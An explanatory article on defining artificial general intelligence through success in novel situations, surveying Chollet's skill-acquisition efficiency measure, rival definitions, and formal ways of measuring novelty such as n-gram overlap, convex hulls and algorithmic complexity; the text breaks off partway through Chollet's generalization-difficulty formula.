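# Defining artificial general intelligence by reasoning about novel situations

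## What the definition claims and why people want it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike a program that can only play chess or recognize faces. Researchers and companies have used the term for decades without agreeing on what a system must do to qualify. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives a typical short definition. It defines AGI as a human-level or better ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks, and says such a system "conceivably could handle novel situations". It also says that no universally accepted test for AGI exists.

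Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) make novel situations the main condition rather than a secondary one. Under these definitions, a system is an AGI only if it succeeds in situations unlike those in its training. A system that only rearranges what it absorbed in training does not qualify, however well it performs. *ARC-AGI Series*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a well-known family of puzzle tests for AI, defines an AGI in this way, as a system that can adapt to problems that it has not seen before and that its developers did not anticipate.

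### Training, generalization and memory

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers collect text from web pages, books and computer code and cut it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An optimization procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and this repeats over trillions of tokens.

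Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about the world into the model. It learns them to the extent that they help it predict the next word, and they help a great deal. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), regards next-word prediction as a special task for this reason.

Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs, and a human rater or an automatic checker scores the attempts. The training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that scored well. Training data means everything that shaped the model's parameters, including the data from these later rounds. This matters for any claim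 about novelty, because a model that practised on a hundred thousand machine-made puzzles has already encountered them, even if none ever appeared on a web page.

Generalization means handling situations that differ from earlier ones. For example, a model trained on many copies of "17 + 25 = 42" can produce 42 from memory. But there are about eight quadrillion ways to pair two eight-digit numbers, far more than any training set could hold, so a model that reliably adds such numbers cannot be looking up the sums and must have learned something that carries over to new digits. That may well be a procedure that its training data demonstrated thousands of times, so people who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the new sum was a novel situation.

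Test scores alone do not settle such disagreements. AI researchers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A fixed set lets every laboratory repeat the measurement on the same problems, but it also means the problems can leak. People post them online and discuss the solutions, and both end up in the training data of later models, which researchers call contamination. For example, a model might be able to work out 40% of the questions on a 100-question test unaided. If half the questions, easy and hard alike, are in its training data and it recalls their answers perfectly, it will get those 50 right and about 20 of the rest, for a published score of about 70. A model that can work out 70% of the questions and remembers none would get the same score.

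### The definition as a schema

Novelty-based definitions differ in wording, but most of them fit one pattern with blanks to fill:

*A system is an AGI if, in situations novel relative to a body of experience E, it reaches performance level L, by reasoning and not by recombining parts of E.*

A situation is novel only relative to some body of experience, E, so whether it counts as novel can depend on the choice of E. If E is the system's own training data, a type of puzzle may count as novel even if engineers foresaw it and wrote a special tool for it. If E also includes what the developers knew, as ARC Prize's wording requires, the same puzzle is not novel. L sets how well the system must perform and whom it is compared with, such as an average adult, an expert or the best expert alive.

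Unlike the rest of the definition, the final clause concerns how a system arrives at its answers. Two systems could answer every question identically and still receive opposite verdicts, because one reasoned and the other pieced its answers together from existing parts. A benchmark records only the answers, so anyone applying the clause needs further evidence about the process. They also have to state what counts as a part. If single letters count, every English sentence recombines old material, but hardly any does if a part has to be a whole page.

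The views of the people Musser interviewed show how much the verdict on AGI depends on how the blanks are filled. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, on the ground that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their argument relies on novelty, but with an easy standard of novelty and a modest L. Joscha Bach, an early proponent of AGI research, withholds the label because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first, which is in effect a limit on the size of E. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does his work faster but does nothing he could not do himself, and he misses a creative spark in it. His complaint is partly about L and partly about how the system goes about its work.

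### Two rival definitions

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a rival definition based on work. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, only job performance matters. A system that had seen every kind of contract and audit during training, and only reproduced the right one, would qualify if it outperformed human workers at most of what employers pay for. In practice, this definition is closer to the novelty-based one than that example suggests, because jobs involve situations that nobody planned for, and a system working without help would have to handle some of them. ARC Prize accepts automating most valuable work as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes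 a new statement of principles in which AGI is less prominent than in the charter.

The rival definition is based on breadth of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or surpass a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency at them. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of test results, and gives each a weight of 10%. One of the ten is "on-the-spot reasoning", the ability to solve novel problems that learned habits and schemas alone will not solve. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored none of the ten points for this ability, and GPT-5 (2025) scored seven. Their total scores were 27% and 57%, so on-the-spot reasoning accounts for seven of the thirty points gained. Only a score of 100% signifies AGI, so success on novel problems is necessary,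 but a system could reach 90% without it. *Levels of AGI*, a related framework from Google DeepMind, also uses breadth as one of its two dimensions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes these dimensions as how well a system performs particular tasks and how general its ability is across tasks.

### The complaint about bought skill

People who want a novelty requirement usually object to what scores measure. The best-known version of this objection is in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), written while Chollet was a researcher at Google. He argued that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer with unlimited data can reach any level of skill. The developer can gather examples until almost any case a tester could pose is close to one already collected. The score rises, but it doesn't measure how far the system could go beyond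 its examples. It also doesn't reflect how many examples the system needed, so a system that needed a hundred can get the same score as one that needed a hundred million. Chollet went on to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

Chollet's main illustration was chess. When a person plays chess well, observers reasonably infer that the person is intelligent, because no one is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine that reached the same level another way. Chollet concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. He used this to answer a common complaint among AI researchers, that critics change the standard for intelligence each time a machine succeeds at something. He thought the critics had a point,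 because the intelligence a chess program displays belongs to the people who wrote it.

The complaint has limits. Chollet himself noted that performance on a task is a good measure when the task is all that anyone wants from the system. A firm that needs its invoices processed has no reason to care whether the software was trained on similar invoices. The requirement to handle novel situations matters where nobody can list the situations in advance, and Chollet mentioned fully self-driving cars, household robots and personal assistants as fields where such flexibility was becoming important. The distinction between general ability and skill gained from training data also becomes harder to see as the data cover more situations. If the data cover nearly everything that people ordinarily ask of a system, the difference will show mainly in unusual cases and in work that nobody has done before.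 ARC Prize cares about such new work because it regards a general ability to acquire skills and to reason as a prerequisite for an intelligence that could accelerate innovation.

### From Descartes to the "stochastic parrot"

Long before computers, people suspected that a machine could excel at many things and still lack reason. In 1637 the French philosopher Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method*, imagined machines that looked and acted like people and proposed two tests for telling the two apart. The first test was conversation. A machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in the right place, but it could not arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. The second test was the range of things it could do. Such machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others, and those failures would show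 that they did not act from knowledge. Descartes wrote that reason is "an universal instrument", while a machine's organs need "a particular arrangement for each particular action". He thought it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for all practical purposes, that one machine could contain enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life.

This argument about quantity assumes that each arrangement serves one action. It has little force against a machine in which one arrangement serves a great many, and defenders of language models think a trained network is such a machine. The conversation test is also less convincing now that chatbots give relevant replies on almost any subject. Descartes's refusal to infer a mind from superior performance has lasted better. He observed that some animals do certain things better than people, and that a clock keeps time more exactly than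 anyone can, but that neither fact shows the presence of reason. Chollet makes the same kind of argument about chess.

The idea came up again among the founders of AI, who disagreed about the field's aim. In 1968 Marvin Minsky described AI as making machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence in humans. Chollet contrasts this with a view that a later survey attributed to John McCarthy, that the aim was machines that do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". McCarthy's version is already a definition based on novelty and lacks only the clause about recombination.

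That clause owes much of its present popularity to the phrase "stochastic parrot", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In that paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They argued that languages pair forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. Readers then supply the meaning, they argued, because people cannot help interpreting fluent text as the work of someone who intended something by it. They also cited experiments in which researchers edited tests of language understanding to remove accidental cues, and so showed that models had been relying on those cues. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington,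 said more plainly in an interview with Tech Brew (2021) that a system learns patterns from its training data and reproduces them when people use it.

The phrase combines the claim that models stitch old sequences together with the claim that they do so without access to meaning. Novelty-based definitions of AGI adopt the first claim. A system could conceivably solve a new problem by combining old material and still have no access to meaning in Bender's sense, so evidence about one claim does not settle the other. The paper was about the models of its day, chiefly Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3, which came before developers routinely trained models with large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

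Bender has since tried to narrow how people use the phrase "stochastic parrot". In *Stochastic Parrots*, a May 2026 post, she explains it as an attempt to make vivid what language models do when people use them to synthesize text, and disowns the slogan "AI is a stochastic parrot". She has not given up the underlying view that language models only manipulate form, which she maintained in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview published that February. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, an October close reading of the original passage, calls the analogy increasingly contested.

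### What hangs on the wording

The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared on the release of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". Neither tied the claim to a definition. Huang had also said that AGI had arrived in March, as Jacobs (2026) reported in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO*, but then he was responding to a definition. The podcaster Lex Fridman had just proposed to him that an AGI would be a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang remarked that Fridman had not said the company must last, and he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Both of his statements to Fridman can be true, because the claim that AGI had arrived depends entirely on Fridman's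 definition.

According to Jacobs, contract terms at OpenAI and Microsoft also depend on whether anyone has "achieved" AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a profile of human abilities or on efficiency in learning new skills. Under work-based definitions, he could not reach a verdict without evidence that the systems were replacing labor. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and his evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so his verdicts may not hold for the systems of late 2026. Higher scores would not by themselves make the definitions agree, though, because each family counts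 a different thing as achieving AGI.

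## What "novel" can mean

A situation is novel relative to a body of experience, so anyone who defines general intelligence by novelty must say whose experience counts. They must also say how much detail to include when describing a situation and how to measure how much it differs from earlier ones.

### New to whom

Chollet distinguished two standards of generalization. System-centric generalization is a system's ability to handle situations that it has not itself met. An engineer can measure it by training an image classifier on some photographs and counting its errors on others. This measure does not account for what the engineer knew about photographs and built into the program. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met, so it treats the developer as part of the system. This standard applies even to programs that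 learn nothing. If an engineer studies a sample of photographs and writes fixed rules for sorting them, the errors on photographs outside the sample show how well the rules work beyond what the engineer saw.

In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles common in intelligence tests. It meets the first standard but fails the second. A fresh puzzle was new to the program, but Evans knew the type and had worked out the general solution in advance. Chollet credits the developers in such cases, as he does with chess programs. He thinks people do well by both standards. They adapt quickly to situations they have little experience of, and they also cope with situations that no human met during the evolution of the species, where evolution corresponds to the developer.

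Developer-aware novelty requires a situation to be new to both the system and its developers, which is hard to verify. Someone can search a training corpus, but nobody keeps a record of everything that several hundred engineers had thought of. A language model's training data may also contain a puzzle that no engineer ever read, such as one from an obscure web forum. That puzzle is new to the developers but not to the system, so it doesn't meet the standard.

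Whether a situation is novel also depends on whether "experience" means everything a system has encountered or only what it has retained. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines experience as every state of the world that the agent has encountered, and distinguishes this from what the agent remembers. Under this definition, the contents of a page that a model processed once among trillions of tokens are familiar, even if the page left no trace in the parameters. Outsiders can check novelty in this sense if they have the corpus, but the definition also counts as familiar any problem that the model has encountered but must work out afresh.

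Boult and colleagues also distinguish what is new in the world from what looks new to the agent. A transmission fault can make a familiar scene look new to a camera, and the scene can change in ways the camera cannot detect. An agent may also classify something new as something familiar. This does not always cause failure, because the old response sometimes works.

Other researchers have chosen different standards of comparison. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations* (2023) treats novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. Calling a scientific idea novel usually means that nobody has published it, which is rarely feasible to check. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), which describes a system that generates theories from published papers, uses a weaker standard called "qualified novelty".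 The researchers compared each theory only with the papers that the system had retrieved while generating it, so a theory could pass and still repeat a paper that the search had missed.

### Degrees of generalization

Chollet also ranked generalization by how far new situations depart from earlier ones. He put systems that do not generalize at all at the lowest level, such as a tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible continuation and a sorting algorithm proved correct. Both can handle inputs they have never received, but those inputs involve no uncertainty.

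The next degree is local generalization, which means handling new cases from a known distribution after seeing many examples from it. A classifier generalizes locally if it trains on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs and can then tell them apart in new pictures of the same size. Broad generalization covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen, a test he credits to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In 2019, he thought that arguably no AI system had reached this degree. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks, across a wide range of domains, that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly some other intelligent species.

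The degree of generalization a system shows depends on the data behind its performance as well as on the performance itself. Chollet's objection to skill gained from large amounts of data applies even to a lookup table that finds the nearest stored input and returns the response stored with it. With a dense enough record, the table could play any video game well, but it would still generalize only locally. In Wozniak's kitchen test, a robot that had trained in fifty kitchens and made coffee in a stranger's kitchen would show something like broad generalization. If it had trained in ten million kitchens, making the same coffee would show only local generalization, because the stranger's kitchen would come from a distribution it had already sampled well.

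### A sum that is both new and familiar

Whether an addition problem counts as novel depends on whether we mean the specific sum or addition in general. There are about 8.1 × 10^23 ordered pairs of twelve-digit numbers. Even a corpus of 100 trillion tokens made up entirely of their sums, at ten tokens each, would contain only about one in every 81 billion, so a randomly chosen sum is almost certainly absent from any real corpus.

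The sum is novel as a string of digits, but the procedure for working it out is familiar because it appears many times in the corpus. Schoolbooks explain how to add one column at a time from the right and carry a one when the total reaches ten. Each column involves two digits and a carry of zero or one, so there are only 200 possible cases (10 × 10 × 2), which a few pages of worked examples can cover.

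Other descriptions fall between these two. If every sum in the training data had eight digits or fewer, a twelve-digit sum would also be new in length, although the procedure would be the same. A model that had learned to repeat the same step for each column would still get it right, but one that had learned separate habits for short sums would fail.

Chollet's remark about sorting algorithms applies to this example. A program written to add correctly does not generalize when it adds new numbers. A network that learned addition from examples did generalize during training, because the examples were compatible with many other rules and it learned the right one. But if it has learned the rule exactly, it applies the rule to a twelve-digit sum just as a calculator does. A correct answer on a new sum may therefore be evidence that the network generalized during training, not that it reasoned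 during the test.

The level of description is harder to agree on outside mathematics. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) points out that a horse and a car differ greatly in appearance and structure but both carry people. To a system that knew only horses, a car would be new as an object but not as a means of transport. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to produce new instances of a concept from given instances. He accepts that the same instances can fit several concepts, and that a system that relies heavily on memory can qualify as intelligent. People who want a novelty requirement would reject that second result, but to exclude such a system they would have to say at what level its answers must be new.

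### Overlap with the training text

The simplest measure of distance is whether the same text appears in the training data. Researchers often look for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens, so that partial copies also count. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) applies this test to OLMo and Pythia, two families of models with open training data, using 250 prompts from each of three collections of creative tasks. Nonsense can score high on this kind of originality, so the paper combines the originality score with a quality score using the harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero.

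Measuring novelty by text overlap can produce errors in both directions. A paraphrase of a well-known problem looks new because it shares few long n-grams with the original, and a twelve-digit sum looks new for the reason given above. But an unfamiliar problem will look partly familiar if it uses stock phrases such as "find the smallest positive integer such that".

Comparing texts by meaning handles paraphrase better. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) indexed the complete pretraining corpora of two small model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, and retrieved the passages closest to what the models wrote. It scored closeness with a tool that aligns two texts token by token and tolerates changes in wording and style. High similarity to the closest passages meant low novelty. This does not solve the problem of the sum, because the closest passages would be other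 sums and the score would not show whether the model knew how to add.

Both studies measured how novel the models' writing was, but a definition of AGI based on novel situations depends on how novel the situations are. Researchers could compare test questions with a model's training data in much the same way, but only if they had the data. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish theirs, so the method works best on other models, which nobody proposes to call AGI.

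### A change of distribution

Statisticians often ask whether the test cases come from the same source as the training data, rather than comparing individual items. Cases that don't are called out of distribution. For example, night-time photographs are out of distribution for a classifier trained only on daylight photographs. This definition works well when a researcher controls the source. It is much harder to apply to a model trained on a large part of the web, because that source contains almost every kind of text, and few questions clearly fall outside it.

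Judging whether an example falls outside a distribution requires knowing its source, because examples from within the distribution can also be very improbable. Suppose a corpus contains many sums of two twelve-digit numbers, with the digits chosen at random. Any particular pair of numbers has a one in 8.1 × 10^23 chance of appearing in a given sum. The next sum from that source would therefore be extremely improbable, even though it came from the same distribution.

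A change of distribution may also make no difference to the task. Boult and colleagues show this with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They took a near-optimal program that simulated the physics of one version and tested it, without letting it adapt, in versions with different physics. Within reasonable limits, it did just as well when they changed gravity or the length of the pole, although its simulation still used the old values. It did worse when a steady sideways force acted on the cart, and the further the force was from the value the program assumed, the worse it did. All these versions were new to the program, but only some required it to act differently. Boult and colleagues therefore measure regret, meaning how much worse an agent does than it would with the best available action, separately from novelty.

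### Inside and outside the data

Critics of neural networks sometimes say that they only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between their examples, and cannot extrapolate beyond them. The usual geometric definition treats each example as a point. The convex hull of the examples is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, which on a flat surface is the area inside a rubber band around the points. A point *x* is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the examples *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

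*x* = λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + … + λₙ*x*ₙ, where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

A system interpolates when it handles a point inside the convex hull of its training data, and extrapolates when the point is outside. Extrapolation would be a good criterion of novelty if it were rare and difficult.

In high dimensions, new points tend to fall outside the convex hull of the training data (the smallest convex shape that contains it), even when they come from the same distribution. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues this using a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of *N* earlier points if *N* is below 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely inside if *N* is above it. The theorem describes a limit, but as a rough guide the threshold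 is about 51 points in 20 dimensions and 11 trillion in 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the underlying reason: in many dimensions, most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius holds over 99% of the volume.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images from three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs). They converted each image into 512 numbers in several ways, including with a trained image-recognition network, and then kept only some of the numbers. With 10 numbers per image, 81% to 95% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share was 12% to 52% with 20 numbers and 0% to 22% with 30.

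Even when data vary in only a limited number of ways, as natural images do, keeping new points inside the hull can require a very large number of examples. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points along a single curve, where one number locates each point. The curve bent through many dimensions, and the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained it. They also warned that the two-dimensional maps researchers often use to picture their data can mislead. They used eight popular methods to map all the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and the maps wrongly made many corners appear to lie between others.

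These results undermine the claim that networks succeed only by interpolating, at least in the geometric sense. Image classifiers that beat people at their task do so on points outside the hull. But extrapolation in this sense is too common to be a useful requirement, since a classifier extrapolates whenever it is given a new picture of an ordinary cat. A point's distance from the hull might be more informative than whether it is inside or outside. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all the test images in its image-classification tasks lay outside the hull, but that the extrapolation was "significant yet limited". The hull is also a poor test when the dimensions outnumber the examples. Three points in a room form a flat triangle, and a fourth point placed at random will almost never lie exactly on it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing the hull "ultimately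 useless" in such cases.

Whether a situation counts as novel also depends on how one turns it into numbers. If each sum of two twelve-digit numbers is a point in a plane, with one number on each axis, then four sums at the corners of the range put all the others inside the hull. A sum inside that hull may well fall outside the hull formed when each sum is instead represented by the long list of numbers a network uses internally.

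### Program length and edits

Algorithmic complexity comes closer to the idea of a familiar procedure. The complexity of an object *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also gives the conditional version, K(*y*|*x*), the length of the shortest program that produces *y* given *x* as input. If *x* is everything a system has experienced, K(*y*|*x*) measures how much of *y* the system could not have got from that experience.

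This measure handles the twelve-digit sum correctly. Picking out one pair from 8.1 × 10^23 takes about 79 bits, so the question contains that much new information. But once a program has the question and the corpus, it needs only a short instruction to find the method of addition and apply it, so the step from question to answer is not new.

The measure must apply to that step and not to the whole situation, because otherwise the most novel situation would be pure noise. A long string of random digits is hard to produce from any corpus, but we learn nothing about a system by asking it to predict one. For this reason, Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, measures the difficulty of a generalization by applying conditional complexity to solutions.

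The practical obstacle is that no program can compute K for every input. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, describes a common substitute, which uses an ordinary file compressor. If Z(*x*) is the compressed size of *x*, and *xy* is the two files joined together, the normalized compression distance is

NCD(*x*, *y*) = [Z(*xy*) − min(Z(*x*), Z(*y*))] / max(Z(*x*), Z(*y*)).

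For example, two files might compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes. If the joined file compresses to 130, they have much in common and the distance is 0.25. If it compresses to 220, the compressor has detected nothing in common and the distance is 1. But a file compressor detects repeated strings, not that two different sums follow the same procedure, so in practice the substitute comes close to measuring overlap again.

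Alspector's own proposal measures novelty by how much an agent must revise its representation of a situation to perform well when something new happens. That representation might be a network of concepts and the relations between them. His main example is the coronavirus that appeared in 2019. People who knew only that it was an infectious disease could already recommend quarantine and handwashing. They had to add a fact about how it spread through the air before they recommended masks, and vaccine developers had to add its molecular structure. The virus's novelty therefore depended on the task, ranging from barely new for recommending quarantine to very new for developing a vaccine.

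This is useful for defining AGI because it ties novelty to what a system has to learn. But the number of edits depends on the representation, and two systems that perform equally well may represent the same situation differently. Such a representation is also hard to read from a large neural network. Alspector acknowledged that his framework still needed theoretical justification and experimental tests.

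Most of these measures fit a general form that Boult and colleagues give. They call a new state of the world *w′* novel if

min D(*w*, *w′*) > δ, taken over every earlier state *w* in the agent's experience.

D is a measure of dissimilarity that depends on the task, and δ is a threshold. For a state to count as novel, even the closest earlier state must be further away than δ. Two distinct states can have a dissimilarity of zero if the difference does not matter for the task. Boult and colleagues note that any task has infinitely many theories of novelty, one for each choice of D, δ and the other components. Their formula can be used to state a choice of measure precisely, but not to decide which measure to choose.

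### Goodman on similarity

Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972; French translation, Goodman, 2020) that no measure captures the real similarity between situations independently of anyone's purpose. He pointed out that any two things have some property in common, so if one shared property were enough, everything would be similar to everything else. If similarity required sharing every property, nothing would be similar to anything else, because no two things share them all.

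Counting shared properties does not help, because if every class of things counts as a property, every pair of objects shares the same number of them. In a world of three objects, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the pair itself and the class of all three. In a world of *n* objects, any two share exactly 2^(n−2) classes, because each of the other *n* − 2 objects may be in or out. Quine (1969) made the related point that defining similarity by shared properties leaves the unpromising task of settling what counts as a property.

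An obvious reply is that some properties matter more than others. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* lists a "sparse conception" of properties, on which not every class corresponds to a real property, as one of the ways to avoid the absurd result. Psychologists have also built precise models of similarity that weight the features of things by how salient they are in a given context. Goodman's argument does not rule out such models, since he accepted that similarity is clear enough within a context and objected to treating it as fixed outside one. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander might group the bags by shape and color, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

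Goodman applied the same argument to predictions. He was certain that the future would resemble the past, but he did not know in what way. If several measurements lie on a straight line, the next one may fall off the line, but it will still lie on some curve that passes through all the earlier points. Similarly, after an AI model solves a problem, a skeptic can nearly always find a description under which the problem resembles something in the training data, and an admirer can find one under which it resembles nothing there. Neither has established much unless they chose the description before they saw the result.

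### No Free Lunch

Requiring success in wholly novel situations, which have nothing in common with past experience under any useful description, would not resolve these difficulties, because no system could meet that requirement except by luck. The No Free Lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results, show why.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method must specify a guess for each of the seven records the person might have on waking, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining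 one. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method therefore has an expected error rate of one half, and predicting that breakfast will be as it was before does no better than predicting the opposite.

The theorems depend on the assumption that all histories are equally probable. Under this assumption, after two bad breakfasts the third is as likely to be good as bad, so the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe this as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. They take the theorems to show that any method that works from data alone must have an inductive bias, a built-in preference among conclusions that the data equally allow.

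Goldblum and colleagues argue that the real world is far more structured than this assumption implies. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000, but real datasets compress well, and seemingly unrelated ones share a tendency toward simple structure. Goldblum and colleagues also tested networks designed for images on tables of data about airline delays and web page clicks, rearranged as pictures. Although these looked nothing like photographs, the networks still favored the correct labels over random ones. GPT-3 favored number sequences with simple rules, and even language models with random parameters had some preference for simplicity. An earlier paper, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), shows that there is a free lunch if one gives simple, structured problems more weight than the rest.

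This evidence comes from problems that people found worth recording, so it does not guarantee that the next problem will share their structure. If a new situation shared no structure with their experience or built-in biases, a system or a person could only guess. A definition based on novelty must therefore require less than total novelty. Chollet's description of extreme generalization does this by allowing new tasks to share abstract features with old ones. The twelve-digit sum meets the same condition too easily, because it shares a complete method of solution with earlier sums.

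The definition also needs a scope, because people do not handle every kind of structure well either. Chollet cites experiments in which people came close to finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest. People are good at puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively helpless in four or more. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only within a limited range of tasks, and that AI researchers should take that range as their reference. By his standard, a system could fail at four-dimensional puzzles and still count as general, as a person does.

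## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A definition of AGI that requires less than total novelty has to state how much of a solution a system must work out for itself. Chollet (2019) gave the most detailed answer in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. His measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills accounts for its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it was to generalize from that experience, and he wrote a formula for each. ARC Prize bases its short definition on his, and calls a system an AGI if it can match the learning efficiency of humans.

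### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In Chollet's formalism, a task generates situations and scores the responses to them. Chess is a task, and a position on the board is a situation. With each score, the task returns feedback, which may reveal all of the score, part of it, or nothing until much later. A chess player who learns only at the end that she has lost receives delayed feedback.

An intelligent system generates a skill program, and the program, rather than the system, responds to the situations of one task. The program may have some working memory. For example, if a learning algorithm trains a neural network to play a video game, the algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. This account attributes skill to the program and intelligence to whatever produced it.

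In each cycle of the training phase, the task presents a situation, the system generates a skill program, the program responds, the task returns a score and feedback, and the system updates its state. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the curriculum. A curriculum can represent lessons from a teacher or, because the responses can affect what comes next, the system's own experiments.

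When training ends, the system generates one last skill program. The evaluation phase tests this program on a new series of situations, and the system can no longer revise it. The program's skill is its average total score over all possible evaluations. The tester sets a skill threshold, θ, at which a program counts as having solved the task. Chollet presents the frozen program as a conceptual device for measuring what a system has learned at a given moment. He does not intend it to describe a school exam, in which a person keeps adapting.

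### Generalization difficulty

Chollet measures knowledge by algorithmic complexity, which he writes H instead of K.

Let *Sol* be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in evaluation, and let *TrainSol* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Generalization difficulty is

GD = H(*Sol* | *TrainSol*) / H(*Sol*).

The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces *Sol* from *TrainSol*. If *Sol* has a complexity of 100 bits and that program is 40 bits long, the difficulty is 0.4.

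Chollet describes this quantity in words as the fraction of the solution that the training-time solution explains, but his formula gives the fraction that it does not explain. He must have meant the formula, because he also writes that a task has zero difficulty if the shortest program that is optimal in training is also good enough in evaluation.

Addition has a difficulty of about zero for a system that trains on a million eight-digit sums and then has to add twelve-digit numbers. The shortest program that gets all the training sums right is the schoolbook method, which is far shorter than a list of a million answers and also works for twelve-digit numbers.

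In Chollet's example of how difficulty arises, a program must label points on a line as true or false. Its training data label −0.75 false and 0.15 true. One of the shortest rules that fits both points is "true if greater than zero", but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have answered correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. That program is longer, and its extra length brought no benefit during training. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes a longer program than fitting past data does, and that a system that only finds the simplest fit to its past data can do well only on tasks of zero difficulty.

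### Priors and experience

The formula above ignores what the developers built in, so it measures only system-centric novelty. For the developer-aware version, Chollet adds the initial system, IS₀, which includes its learning algorithm and everything it has stored when training on the task begins:

GD = H(*Sol* | *TrainSol*, IS₀) / H(*Sol*).

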